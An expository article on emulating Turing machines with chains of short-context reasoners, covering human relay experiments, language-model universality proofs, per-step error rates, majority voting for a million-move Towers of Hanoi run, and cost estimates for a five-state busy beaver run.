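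A reader of the results proposed that every Nth player should only organise the notes. He expected that players without this instruction would try to write code first, get frustrated and start tidying too late. The player with the ten-page document replied that at least one group had thought of the same rule and written it into its notes.

If every fourth player only tidies, the relay loses a quarter of its working turns, so the other players must each get a third more done to make up for it. For someone who spends six of the ten minutes reading, that means spending about 80 seconds less on reading. Tidying seems likely to save that much time when there are ten pages of notes, but it can't when there is only half a page. The experiment did not compare relays with and without a tidier. The player who replied thought it helped even more to divide the problem into pieces that someone could solve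 without knowing the rest, but admitted that this often fails for bugs, because finding one requires understanding both the problem and the code.

### Following a rule and finding one

Relay players have to decide what to do next, whereas in an emulation the rule table decides. The puzzle about sums to 100 contains both kinds of work. Let W(n, k) be the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive integers no larger than k. Each such sum either has no k in it or has at least one, and taking one k away from the second kind leaves a sum to n − k. Therefore:

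W(n, k) = W(n, k−1) + W(n−k, k)

Here W(0, k) and W(n, 1) are both 1, and the answer to the puzzle is W(100, 100) − 1, since 100 on its own does not count. Once someone has written down this rule, strangers can fill in the table one entry each, without knowing what it is for. This takes at most 4,950 additions, or just under 14 hours at ten seconds each. A chain of people who can only add will never find the rule, though an experienced programmer might find it in a few minutes.

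Ought also tested the rule-following half, with one person. Derek Elkins, an engineer there, built Affable, a question-answering program that records its human user's actions and reuses them. He used it to carry out the steps of an abstract machine for the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that has only functions and is as powerful as a Turing machine. He asked it to evaluate two short expressions. One applies a function that returns its input. The other applies a function that takes two inputs and returns the first, so the user has to look past the most recent variable to find an older one. The actions recorded for those two were enough to evaluate any expression, including exponentiation and expressions that loop forever. Elkins confirmed this by reading the records as program code. The records do the same job as the cache for the two-list tape.

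The failure of 41 programmers to count the pandigital step numbers is little evidence against emulation, because they had to choose a method, judge other people's half-finished methods and understand a growing program. An emulating reasoner does none of that. Elkins's success is also little evidence that strangers can solve a puzzle piece by piece, because he knew the machine's rules before he started.

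The relay also differed from a context limit in that it restricted how long each player could think, to ten minutes, rather than how much text they could take in. Ought also limited time in another series of experiments that year, in which 7 to 10 people at a time answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They worked in a tree of sub-questions, mostly with 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, about twelve times as long. If those hours are elapsed time with several people at work, the extra labour was greater still. Ought suspected that the frantic pace made the task harder than necessary, and became more hopeful about limiting text instead, for example to 400 characters in and out of each piece. It also began to let people with full background information answer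 the less interesting sub-questions directly, because the full trees took too long to finish.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a turn lasts L minutes, and a player needs r minutes to read in and w to write notes. A problem that needs P minutes of work then takes P / (L − r − w) turns, rounded up. With ten-minute turns, four minutes of reading and two of writing, a one-hour problem takes 15 turns, or two and a half hours. With 20-minute turns, it takes five turns, or about an hour and 40 minutes. But if r + w grows to ten minutes, players with ten-minute turns never finish the problem, however many join. The ten-page document had reached that point. A chain that passes on pointers to a stored tape avoids this because its questions stay short.

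The formula leaves out mistakes and anything a player knew but did not write down. Ought's experiment did not measure any of these effects separately. Studies of microtask programming, in which developers build software through tasks of a few minutes each, come closer to doing so.

Aghayi and LaToza, in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, randomly assigned 28 developers to build the same online-shopping service in one of two ways. Fourteen worked alone on ordinary programming tasks. The others worked in two groups of seven, on tasks that each showed a single function and had a 15-minute limit. Every session lasted four hours. On average, a developer working alone got 5.3 of the 39 required behaviours to work, and a group of seven got 29.5. Each developer completed 1.6 behaviours per hour when working alone and 1.2 in a group, so splitting up the work reduced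 each person's output by about a quarter.

That quarter is small compared with the relay's troubles, and it includes some work that the lone developers skipped. People in the groups spent a fifth of their time reviewing each other's code, and they wrote far more tests. But the comparison leaves out the time spent preparing the tasks. In an industrial project that Aghayi and LaToza cite, a designer and an engineer prepared for two weeks before six workers built a web app in four weeks. If everyone worked full time, preparation added a sixth to the labour, although part of that was design work that any project needs. The relay players had to divide up the work themselves, ten minutes at a time.

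Getting started took a long time even with prepared tasks. In an earlier trial of the same programming environment, *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019), participants took 24 minutes on average to submit their first task, while the median coding task took about four. Only 21 of their 31.5 hours went into tasks that they submitted. Participants went through most of this startup time once and then did many tasks, but a relay that brought in a new person for each task would repeat it every time. In the later experiment, groups submitted their first task after 44 minutes, against 164 for people working alone, but the groups' first tasks averaged only seven lines of code, against 51. The time to the first line is a fairer comparison, at 39 minutes for groups and 52 for people working alone.

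Emulation has less of this overhead, since a worker learns one rule table and can use it for every step. *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) gives an idea of how much remains when the steps are fixed. In the experiment, 110 people did arithmetic, sorting or transcription, both as one task and as a series of small ones. For arithmetic, they either added up a ten-item receipt however they liked or saw one item at a time and added it to a running total. The running total works like a machine's state and each item like the symbol under the head. Going item by item took about 42 seconds longer, roughly four seconds per item, much of it probably spent typing the intermediate sums. Across all three kinds of work, people made fewer mistakes with the small tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that writing down the intermediate results reduced the mental work.

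This experiment tests the effect of losing one's train of thought, not of handing work over to a stranger, because the same person did all ten additions. In some rounds, the researchers interrupted people eight times with a separate sum. The interruptions slowed down those who were adding up a whole receipt and hardly affected those who kept a running total. Over all three kinds of work, this difference was only a trend (p just under 0.10). Still, it fits Turing's argument that a worker can stop anywhere as long as the note contains everything needed to continue. A running total meets this condition, but even a ten-page note fails to if it only records abandoned approaches.

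Mistakes are a problem for both relays and emulations. If one player in twenty leaves a bug that nobody later finds, a chain of 41 players has only about a 12% chance of ending without one. Later relay players can at least correct earlier work because they see all the code, but ten minutes was too short to find one bad line in a large program. In Aghayi and LaToza's groups, reviewers rejected 89 of the 224 submissions they looked at, and only 54% of the submitted code remained at the end. The steps of an emulated Turing machine also need checking, though checking one is much easier than reviewing code.

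## Experiments with language models that execute single steps

A language model suits the reasoner's role better than a volunteer does because it keeps nothing from one call to the next, needs no warm-up, and can be asked the same question again to check the answer. The first experiments tested whether a model can serve as a Turing machine's rule table at all. Later ones measured how long a chain of calls can run before an error occurs.

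### A universal machine run by prompts

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) emulated a universal Turing machine with Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. The machine, U15,2, has 15 states and two symbols, which makes it one of the smallest universal machines known.

The model has no tape of its own, so a short program keeps one in a dictionary, which stores values under names. Each tape cell's name is its number, and two more entries hold the head's position and the prompt for the next call. In each cycle, the program fetches the prompt, inserts the symbol under the head and calls the model. It then searches the answer for instructions in a fixed format and carries them out. It stops when the next prompt is the word "halt".

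Each state has its own prompt. In state A, U15,2 responds to a 0 by writing 0, moving right and switching to state B. It responds to a 1 by writing 1, moving right and staying in A. The prompt for state A sets the result to the first action, adds that the result is the second action if the symbol equals 1, and ends with a request for the result. Suppose the head is at cell 42, which holds a 1. The program inserts the 1, so the condition becomes "if 1==1", and the model should reply with the second action. The program then writes 1 in cell 42, moves the head to cell 43, and sets the prompt for state A as the next one.

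The number 42 never appears in the prompt because the model refers to the current cell by a placeholder, just as the reasoners on the two-list tape refer to stored cells by opaque labels. The prompt therefore stays equally short no matter how far the head moves. Schuurmans also limited the program to operations that a finite automaton can perform, such as matching patterns and adding one to a number, because a reader could otherwise suspect that the program was doing the computing.

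The correctness proof is an induction over cycles that requires only that the model answer every possible prompt correctly. Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 prompts. Schuurmans removed the randomness from the model's choice of words, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer, and sent all 29. Every answer was right, which met the proof's requirement without running a long computation.

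The model does little in each call, only choosing between two strings that are already in the prompt. Every prompt also starts with worked examples that show how the conditions behave, and these include 13 of the 29 cases with their answers. Even so, Schuurmans reported that the method failed with some other language models and that the prompts had to be very terse. Conditions were the hardest part. The model could not reliably handle "if, then, else", so he rewrote every rule with "if, then" alone. He could not get a smaller universal machine with six states and four symbols to work in a readable form, because each of its states needs three conditions in a row.

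### Replacing the store with a queue

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, thought the program around the model weakened this result, because its pattern matching did some of the computation. They replaced the dictionary with a single string of text.

Normally a language model chooses each new word from the most recent text, so once the text outgrows the context, the model can no longer see the beginning. In the new arrangement, the model reads a short window at the front of the string and appends its output to the end, and the window then moves forward by one symbol. Every symbol therefore eventually comes into view again.

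This is how a Lag system works, a model of computation that Hao Wang described in 1963. Each of its rules matches the first few symbols of a string. The system appends the matching rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. For example, if every rule copies the first symbol to the end, the string 0011 becomes 0110, then 1100, and after four steps it is 0011 again. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a window of two symbols is enough to emulate any Turing machine. A few rules have to write two symbols instead of one, because otherwise the string could never grow and the system could do no more than a Turing machine confined to the cells of its input.

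The translation of U15,2 has 2,027 rules over an alphabet of 262 symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues found one prompt with which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly, again with the randomness switched off. By the same kind of induction, the model can run any program, reading two symbols of data at a time.

This removes the addresses and most of the parsing, but it still needs some outside memory, because a string longer than the context has to be stored outside the model and something has to move the window along it. It also makes the emulation slower. A queue gives access only to its front, so when the machine's head turns back towards a cell that has already gone to the end, nearly the whole string has to pass the front first. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) describes the same slowdown in another small-memory construction, by Li and Wang,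 which needs a number of written steps at least proportional to the tape length for each step of the machine. This is prohibitive for many problems, according to the paper. For the machine that runs for 1,000 steps on 500 cells, a full turn of the queue at every step would mean about half a million calls, compared with 1,000 on the two-list tape.

### Untrained networks pass the same test

The third paper in this line, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026), shortened the list to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. Only 14 of the rules write two symbols. An automated search found a prompt that gets Llama 4, a freely available model, to apply all 1,857 rules correctly. The search tried a prompt, collected the rules the model got wrong, and used them to revise the prompt, repeating this until the model got every rule right.

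Lewandowski and colleagues then did the same with networks that had never been trained, whose parameters were still random numbers. Such a network can't follow a prompt, so they trained two small helper networks, one that turns each of the 249 symbols into an input for the random network and one that turns its output back into a symbol. They left the random network unchanged. If the random network was larger than a certain size, which depended on its design, they could find helper networks that let it execute all 1,857 rules correctly. This worked for transformers, the design behind current language models, and for older recurrent networks.

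The random network does part of the computation, because the rules depend on pairs of symbols and the first helper translates each symbol separately, so the network has to combine the two. The helpers supply codes for which the network's arbitrary way of combining them happens to give the right answers.

If a network of random numbers is universal in this sense, then universality doesn't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, or a good one from a bad one. Lewandowski and colleagues accept this and argue that training makes a model easier to program in ordinary language but doesn't extend what it can compute. They therefore see other researchers' findings that language models fail at planning or logic as evidence that nobody found the right prompt, not as evidence of an inherent limit.

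The first half of this is convincing, but the second half proves less than it seems to. The theorem is about a model inside a loop, with an unlimited string and a program for the task already written on it. In that setup, a clerk looking up the 1,857 rules in a printed table would be just as universal as Llama 4. Someone who asks a model to plan a journey provides no loop, unlimited string or program. The theorem also puts no limit on the number of calls, and the emulation might need far more than anyone would pay for.

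### How errors add up

All three proofs assume a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that worked once can fail the next time, and checking each case once is weak evidence of reliability. If every call had the same chance of failing, 1,857 correct answers in a row would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 0.16% at the 95% confidence level. For 29 correct answers, the limit is nearly 10%.

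Let e be the chance that a call gets its step wrong. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that a run of T steps contains no error is

(1 − e)^T

At an error rate of 1% per step, a chain has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 0.1%, 693 steps. For an even chance of completing a million steps, the error rate must be about 0.69 divided by a million, or 7 errors in 10 million calls. A test of a few thousand questions cannot establish a rate that low.

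The best direct measurements of e for Turing-machine steps come from TMBench, the benchmark in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025). The models run tag systems, which are Turing-complete and closely related to Lag systems. A 2-tag system reads the first symbol of a string, appends the text that its rules assign to that symbol, and deletes the first two symbols. One example starts with BAEEC, and its rules include B → D, E → D and C → EEEDD. Reading B gives EECD, reading E gives CDD, and reading C gives DEEEDD. The system halts after 18 steps, when only one symbol is left.

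Wu and colleagues generated 100 such systems at random and asked each model to write out up to 30 steps. Eleven of the systems halt before step 30. A run passes only if every step is correct. The last two columns below are calculated from the pass rate, assuming that every run lasts 30 steps and that all steps are equally hard.

| Model | Runs passed, of 100 | Error per step | Steps at even odds |
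|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 0.2% | 336 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 86 | 0.5% | 138 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82 | 0.7% | 105 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 1.2% | 56 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 54 | 2.0% | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 2.6% | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 4.4% | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 4.9% | 14 |
| o3-mini | 7 | 8.5% | 8 |

All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

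Wu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro continue ten of the runs until it failed, with a limit of 1,000 steps. The first failure came at step 16 and the last at step 683. This is roughly what a constant error rate of 0.2% per step would produce, which gives an even chance of failing before step 336.

They attribute the failures to language models generating text one word at a time, which they argue makes failure inevitable as the number of steps grows. But any process with a constant error rate and no correction eventually fails, including a person computing by hand. The argument doesn't apply to a chain that corrects its errors.

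The benchmark also differs from the relays because each model writes all 30 steps in a single answer, with the earlier steps in view. The string often grows, and the model has to copy it out at every step. Deleting more symbols per step makes the task harder, although the rules are no more complicated. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed steadily when deleting two to nine symbols per step, got worse from ten onwards and almost always failed above 15. Some errors are therefore slips in counting and copying, which a shorter question might prevent.

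Wu and colleagues believe that this ability to follow rules predicts general reasoning ability. For 12 leading models, they found a correlation of 0.88 between pass rate and average score on three mathematics and science tests. Their selection leaves out some models that fit badly. The model o3-mini passed only 7 runs but scored 87% on the competition mathematics test, while DeepSeek-V3 passed 82 and scored 52%. Models that reason at length before they answer did surprisingly badly, and the limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer may have cut some of them off.

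### What voting costs

Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer reduces random errors. In the worst case, where all wrong answers to a question agree, the majority of three answers is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, where e is the error rate of a single answer. At an error rate of 0.1%, that is about three in a million, so a run of a million steps still fails about 95% of the time. With five answers, the probability falls to about one in a hundred million, and a million-step run fails about 1% of the time.

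A majority vote over five answers per step can take fewer than five calls. Once three answers agree, the rest can't change the result, so the system can skip the remaining calls. At low error rates, the first three answers nearly always agree, so the average is barely above three calls per step.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a slightly different rule, under which the system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. To see how reliable this is, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains some number a of wrong votes and a + k right ones. Now swap every vote. The result is a sequence of the same length that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence is more probable than the second by a factor of ((1 − e)/e)^k, whatever a is. The same factor therefore applies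 to all the sequences together, and the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))^k)

The average number of calls depends on how fast the right answer's lead grows. Each vote raises the lead by one with probability 1 − e and lowers it by one with probability e, so the lead grows by 1 − 2e per vote on average and takes about k/(1 − 2e) votes to reach k.

The table applies these formulas to a run of 1,048,575 steps that should succeed with a probability of at least 95%.

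| Error per call | Steps at even odds without voting | Lead needed (k) | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 1% | 69 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2 | 2.0 |

The vote lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps T, so the total number of calls is proportional to T log T. At an error rate of 0.1%, one more vote of lead allows a run about a thousand times longer at the same reliability. The calls that vote on the same step can run in parallel, so voting hardly changes the depth.

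Voting does depend on splitting the task finely. If a call executes m steps, its answer is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^m, and once m is large, two answers rarely match. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the expected cost rises in proportion to 1/(1 − e)^(m−1), and concluded that each call should execute a single step. But their formula treats the cost of a call as proportional to the number of steps it executes, and leaves out the text that every call has to read and write again. At an error rate of 0.1%, executing ten steps per call raises the formula's cost by only 1% and cuts the number of calls by 90%. The formula's cost is 2.7 times as high at 1,000 steps per call, and about 22,000 times as high at 10,000. If a model is as accurate per step when it executes ten in a row as when it executes one, short batches would be cheaper than single steps because they save copying,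 as they do in whole-tape chaining.

### A million moves of the Towers of Hanoi

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 63 moves with six disks and 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves with 20. In an earlier benchmark by Shojaee and colleagues, leading models that wrote out all the moves in one answer usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and practically never with more.

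The new system, MAKER, makes a separate call for each move. The prompt contains the rules of the puzzle, the previous move, the position of all 20 disks, and the strategy:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

The model replies with one move and the resulting position, and both go into the next prompt. This is whole-tape chaining with one step per call. The position and previous move correspond to the Turing machine's configuration, and the strategy corresponds to its rule table. The puzzle suits the method because the position never gets longer than 20 numbers, however many moves the solution takes.

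To choose a model, the researchers first measured error rates on a random sample of the million steps. They could test these steps in parallel because the known strategy let them calculate the correct position at every step in advance. For most real tasks, the correct intermediate results aren't known beforehand.

In this test, the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks increased, and small models without extended reasoning made about as few mistakes as more advanced ones. Among the proprietary models, the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest, but OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole run. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable when called millions of times. They set k, the required lead, to 3, which the formula gives for error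 rates between about 0.02% and 0.37%. They report rates of roughly one in a thousand for answers of normal length.

MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It needed at least three valid answers for each move, which required at least 3,145,725 calls. Nearly every vote ended after three rounds, so it made only a few more calls than that. The shortest answer in the first round was 256 tokens long, mostly the model's reasoning about which disk lies on top. If the other rounds were similar, the models wrote at least 800 million tokens in total.

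### Discarded answers and repeated mistakes

The voting formula assumes that errors are independent, but some in this experiment were not. With independent errors at a rate of one in a thousand, the first two answers would both be wrong on only about one step in a million. Both were wrong much more often when the system accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Certain steps were harder for the model, and it tended to fail on them again.

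MAKER discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and repeats the call. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around 0.1% to around 10%, because a long answer usually meant that the model's reasoning had become confused. At step 539,011, for example, the answer missed that the second-smallest disk lay underneath the smallest one. It listed three legal moves where the strategy implied only one, raised the possibility that "the stacks are not as we think", and repeated itself until it hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. Discarding such answers increases the number of calls slightly, by a factor of 1/v, where v is the fraction of answers that are valid.

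The format check also rejects any position in which one of the disks from 1 to 20 is missing or appears twice. The surrounding program can therefore catch one kind of wrong step without calling the model, because every correct position contains each disk exactly once. A Turing machine's tape has no such rule, although a program could check that a new tape differs from the old one in at most one cell.

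Even with these filters, one step nearly went wrong. Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Many answers moved disk 13 onto a peg that had disk 2 on top, because the model had read that peg's list from the wrong end and mistaken disk 14 for the top disk. These wrong answers made the same move but put disk 13 in different places in the new list, so they counted as two candidates. This split probably helped the correct answer win, since it only had to beat each one separately.

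If the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one on some step, more voting makes the error more certain. One such step is enough to make a chain of a million calls fail. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes or mixing different models to make the votes less correlated.

### The strategy came with the prompt

Meyerson and colleagues deliberately included the strategy in each of the three million calls, to separate carrying out a plan from finding one, and they claim success only at carrying it out. The models are in the same position as Derek Elkins with his abstract machine, or as strangers who fill in a table of sums without knowing its purpose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chain of unreliable calls can accurately emulate a long computation. But a short ordinary program also solves the puzzle, as the paper acknowledges,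 so the experiment doesn't show that such a chain can do anything a program can't.

The paper nevertheless presents the result as a case where many agents solve a problem that a single agent can't. This is true if the single agent has to write out every move itself, but not if it may write and run code, which the researchers left out of their comparison. The claim is about how reliably language models execute steps, and in that respect the comparison with Shojaee and colleagues' 63 moves is striking.

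Making one move per call has since become a standard baseline. *LEAD* (2026) calls it "atomic decomposition" and applies it to the Towers of Hanoi and to Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places on a row by sliding and jumping. Checkers Jumping takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so the position grows much faster with the length of the run than it does in the Towers of Hanoi. A run of 1,023 moves needs ten disks in the Towers of Hanoi and 62 pieces in Checkers Jumping, so each call has about six times as much to copy and the forgetful format loses some of its advantage. A chain of this kind also can't recover from a wrong step that wins its vote, because later calls see only the current position.

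Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to have the calls find the plan as well as carry it out. In a small experiment on multiplying two numbers, again with gpt-4.1-mini, some calls propose how to split a problem into two simpler ones and how to combine the results, other calls vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on the parts, up to five levels deep. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and reached the target of 95% on six-digit ones, well above what the model managed by itself. Unlike in the Turing-machine experiments, the model had to choose the steps. But long multiplication is taught in schools, and descriptions of it are common in the text that models train on. The researchers call the results preliminary and leave open whether some important problems cannot be split into steps small enough for a vote.

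## Costs observed and estimated: calls, money and waiting time

The table compares the constructions. T is the number of steps in the run, S the number of tape cells, k the number of steps per call, and N the number of possible configurations, which grows exponentially with S. Logarithms are to base 2.

| What the reasoners hand on | Total calls | Depth | Context needed | Cells copied | Memory outside the reasoners |
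|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole tape | T/k | T/k | 2S + k | 2ST/k | none |
| Pointers to two lists | T/k | T/k | about 5k | at most 4T | a store |
| A queue of text, read two symbols at a time | up to about TS | same as calls | two symbols and the rules | one or two per call | the queue |
| A question about one cell | up to about 2.41^T | at least T + 1 | the input and about log T digits | one per call | the waiting callers |
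| The same question, with a cache | (T + 1)(S + 2) | at least T + 1 | the input and about log T digits | one per call | a cache about as long as the tape |
| Two configurations, trying every midpoint | about (2N)^(log T) | log T × (1 + log N) | about 3S | about 3S per call | none |
| A shared table of jumps | N(1 + log T) | 1 + log T | about 3S | about 3S per call | a table of N configurations |
| Seven bits and a place in the sequence | exponential in S | same as calls | the input and the reasoner's number | none | a counter |

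Pointers copy the least and need no more calls than any other method, but they require a store. Only the jump table and the midpoint recursion can reduce the depth to well below T/k, and on a long tape both need too many calls to be feasible.

Yang and colleagues prove that a language model that calls itself, with a context about as long as the tape, can carry out the run by writing text proportional to T, with only a constant number of calls open at once. Having few calls open doesn't guarantee a short wait. A loop, for example, keeps only one call open at a time but still has to make all its calls in sequence.

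### A run of 47 million steps

The five-state busy beaver champion, a larger relative of the six-step machine, halts after 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that no five-state, two-symbol machine that halts from a blank tape runs longer. The computer-checked proof covers 181,385,789 machines.

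At one step per call, a chain of reasoners would need 546 days to finish this run if each call took one second, and 15 years if each took ten. If a person did each step in fifteen minutes, the run would take about 1,345 years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation paid members of the public $115 for a 90-minute session playing test games. Paying people at that rate for the whole run would cost about $900 million.

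An ordinary program needs a fraction of a second (0.24 seconds at five nanoseconds per step). Blanchard and colleagues describe runs of this length as "easy to simulate on modern computers".

One second is a reasonable guess for a call to a large model, but the time depends on the network delay and on how long the model takes to read the question and write the answer. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports times for two small models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, that give a lower bound on the writing time. Each forward pass took between 8.7 and 18.8 milliseconds. A pass normally produces one token, so a 20-token answer takes 0.17 to 0.38 seconds to write, excluding network delay and reading time.

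At the other end, Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, sent questions from a laptop to a hosted copy of DeepSeek v3.2, a large open model. Finding one phrase in a long text took 3.6 seconds on average, including network time and the model's reading and writing. A question about one machine step is much shorter. Based on these two figures, the five-state run would take between 95 days and 5.4 years.

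### The bill

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026, has a list price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written, according to the programmer Simon Willison. If reasoners pass pointers and a call for one step reads 200 tokens, mostly the rule table and instructions, and writes 20, each call costs 0.3 cents and the whole run costs about $142,000.

The next table shows how this changes when each call executes k steps. Each extra step adds at most two cells to read, plus one note and two cells to write, at one token each. The times assume 0.8 seconds per call for the network and reading, plus 10 milliseconds per token written. The last column adds voting, where the system repeats each question until one answer is far enough ahead. It assumes an error rate of 0.1% per step and a 95% chance that the whole run is correct.

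| Steps per call | Calls without voting | Tokens read, written | Waiting time | Cost without voting | Cost with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47,176,870 | 200, 20 | 546 days | $142,000 | $425,000 |
| 10 | 4,717,687 | 218, 47 | 69 days | $21,000 | $87,000 |
| 100 | 471,769 | 398, 317 | 22 days | $9,400 | $92,000 |
| 1,000 | 47,177 | 2,198, 3,017 | 17 days | $8,200 | no guarantee |

Without voting, longer calls are always cheaper, but lengthening them further soon saves little. The model has to write about three tokens per step however the run is divided into calls, and at 1,000 steps per call, writing those tokens takes nearly all the time and money.

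Voting changes the best number of steps per call. At ten steps, about 1% of answers contain an error, and a lead of four votes is enough. At 100 steps, nearly 10% contain one, and the lead has to be eight, which cancels the saving on each answer. At 1,000 steps, 63% contain one, and the formula no longer guarantees that voting works. It might still work, because the wrong answers would differ in practice, but if they all agreed, they would win the vote. The votes on one call can run in parallel, so the waiting time would hardly change.

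These estimates are low for a model that reasons before it answers, like the one Meyerson and colleagues used for their million-move run. The shortest answers in that run were about 250 tokens long. At that length and one step per call, the five-state run would cost about $684,000 without voting and $2.1 million with it. But a small, cheap model was accurate enough for the million-move run, so there would be little reason to pay for the flagship.

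Passing the whole tape would cost far more. The tape grows to 12,289 cells by the end of the run and averages roughly 8,000. At one token per cell, one step per call and Astra's price, copying it would bring the total cost to about $23 million.

### Letting a computer run the program

Caching the model's answers avoids nearly all of this expense. The five-state machine requires 10 + 9 × 3 = 37 distinct decisions, counted the same way as the 13 for the six-step machine. Once the model has made each of them, for about 11 cents in total, the surrounding system runs the remaining millions of steps as an ordinary program.

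The model can also directly write a simulator for this machine in a few dozen lines. Writing it would cost 3 cents, at 500 tokens read and 500 written, and the simulator would finish the run in under a second. Its answer is also easier to check, because a person can read a few dozen lines but not 47 million handovers.

For this machine, a better shortcut exists. Suppose the machine is in state A on a blank cell, with n 1s immediately to its right and blanks everywhere else. What it does next depends on the remainder when n is divided by three:

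- If n = 3m, the machine returns to the same situation with 5m + 6 ones, after 5m² + 19m + 15 steps.
- If n = 3m + 1, it returns with 5m + 9 ones, after 5m² + 25m + 27 steps.
- If n = 3m + 2, it halts after 6m + 12 steps.

A blank tape is the case n = 0. The number of 1s then grows to 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, where the machine halts. Applying the rules fifteen times and adding up the steps gives exactly 47,176,870. A chain of fifteen people with pencils could do this arithmetic in an afternoon. But someone had to study the machine to find these rules, and a reasoner who sees only one step at a time has no reason to look for them.

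### Recursive language models

People who build systems from many short contexts today usually combine model calls with ordinary code. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes a design in which a long input is a variable in a Python session, and the model at first sees little more than the input's length and a short opening passage. The model writes code that inspects pieces of the input, sends some of them to other model calls and stores the results in further variables. The variable name works like a pointer, because the model can pass the input on without reading it.

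The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question for this method and three alternatives: giving GPT-5 the whole input at once, an agent that summarises whenever its context fills up, and an agent that reads the input itself but can delegate sub-tasks to other calls. In the first task, the answer depends on a few documents among a thousand. OOLONG requires labelling nearly every line of a list and counting the labels. The last task is to find all pairs of users whose lines fit a description.

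| Method | Thousand documents (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call with the whole input | does not fit | 44.0, $0.14 | 0.1, $0.16 |
| Agent that summarises | 70.5, $0.57 | 46.0, $0.13 | 0.1, $0.13 |
| Agent that can delegate | does not fit | 40.0, $0.85 | 28.4, $1.11 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3, $0.99 | 56.0, $0.43 | 58.0, $0.33 |
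| Recursive model, up to three levels | 92.0, $0.51 | 58.0, $0.51 | 76.0, $0.39 |

The recursive models used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for their sub-calls, and the summarising agent used GPT-5-nano for its summaries, so the prices depend partly on those choices. Summaries did well when most of the input was irrelevant. They failed on the pairs task, where almost every line matters, because a summary has to drop some of the input that a variable would keep.

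The median recursive run cost less than the median single call, but a few runs went badly wrong and raised the average. Some models made far more calls than necessary. On OOLONG, the open model Qwen3-Coder made about 500 sub-calls in an average successful run. Zhang and colleagues had to add a line to its instructions because it otherwise made thousands of calls for basic tasks.

In one recorded run on the pairs task, Qwen3-Coder split 794 lines into eight batches and asked a model to label each batch, which took 76.9 seconds. Plain code then found 131 matching users and listed all 8,515 pairs in 0.002 seconds. Only the labelling needed a language model. Qwen3-Coder repeated the labelling several times to check itself, but the run failed because the model ignored the list it had stored and wrote out a wrong answer of its own.

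The sub-calls in these experiments ran one after another, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the slowest runs to this. The eight batches didn't depend on each other, so they could have run at the same time, which would have cut the wait from 77 seconds to about ten. An emulation can't save time this way because each step depends on the previous one.

Wang repeated part of the work with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on 20 questions per condition. On a simple search, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds in a single call, 89.3 seconds with one level of recursion and 344.5 seconds with two. Accuracy fell from 100% to 85% and then 70%. DeepSeek used 25,200 tokens with one level and 20,100 with two, so the second level's extra time did not come from extra text. Wang attributes it to chains of calls that repeatedly re-checked existing answers. On OOLONG, recursion raised DeepSeek's score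 from 0% to 42% but lowered Kimi K2's from 87% to 60%.

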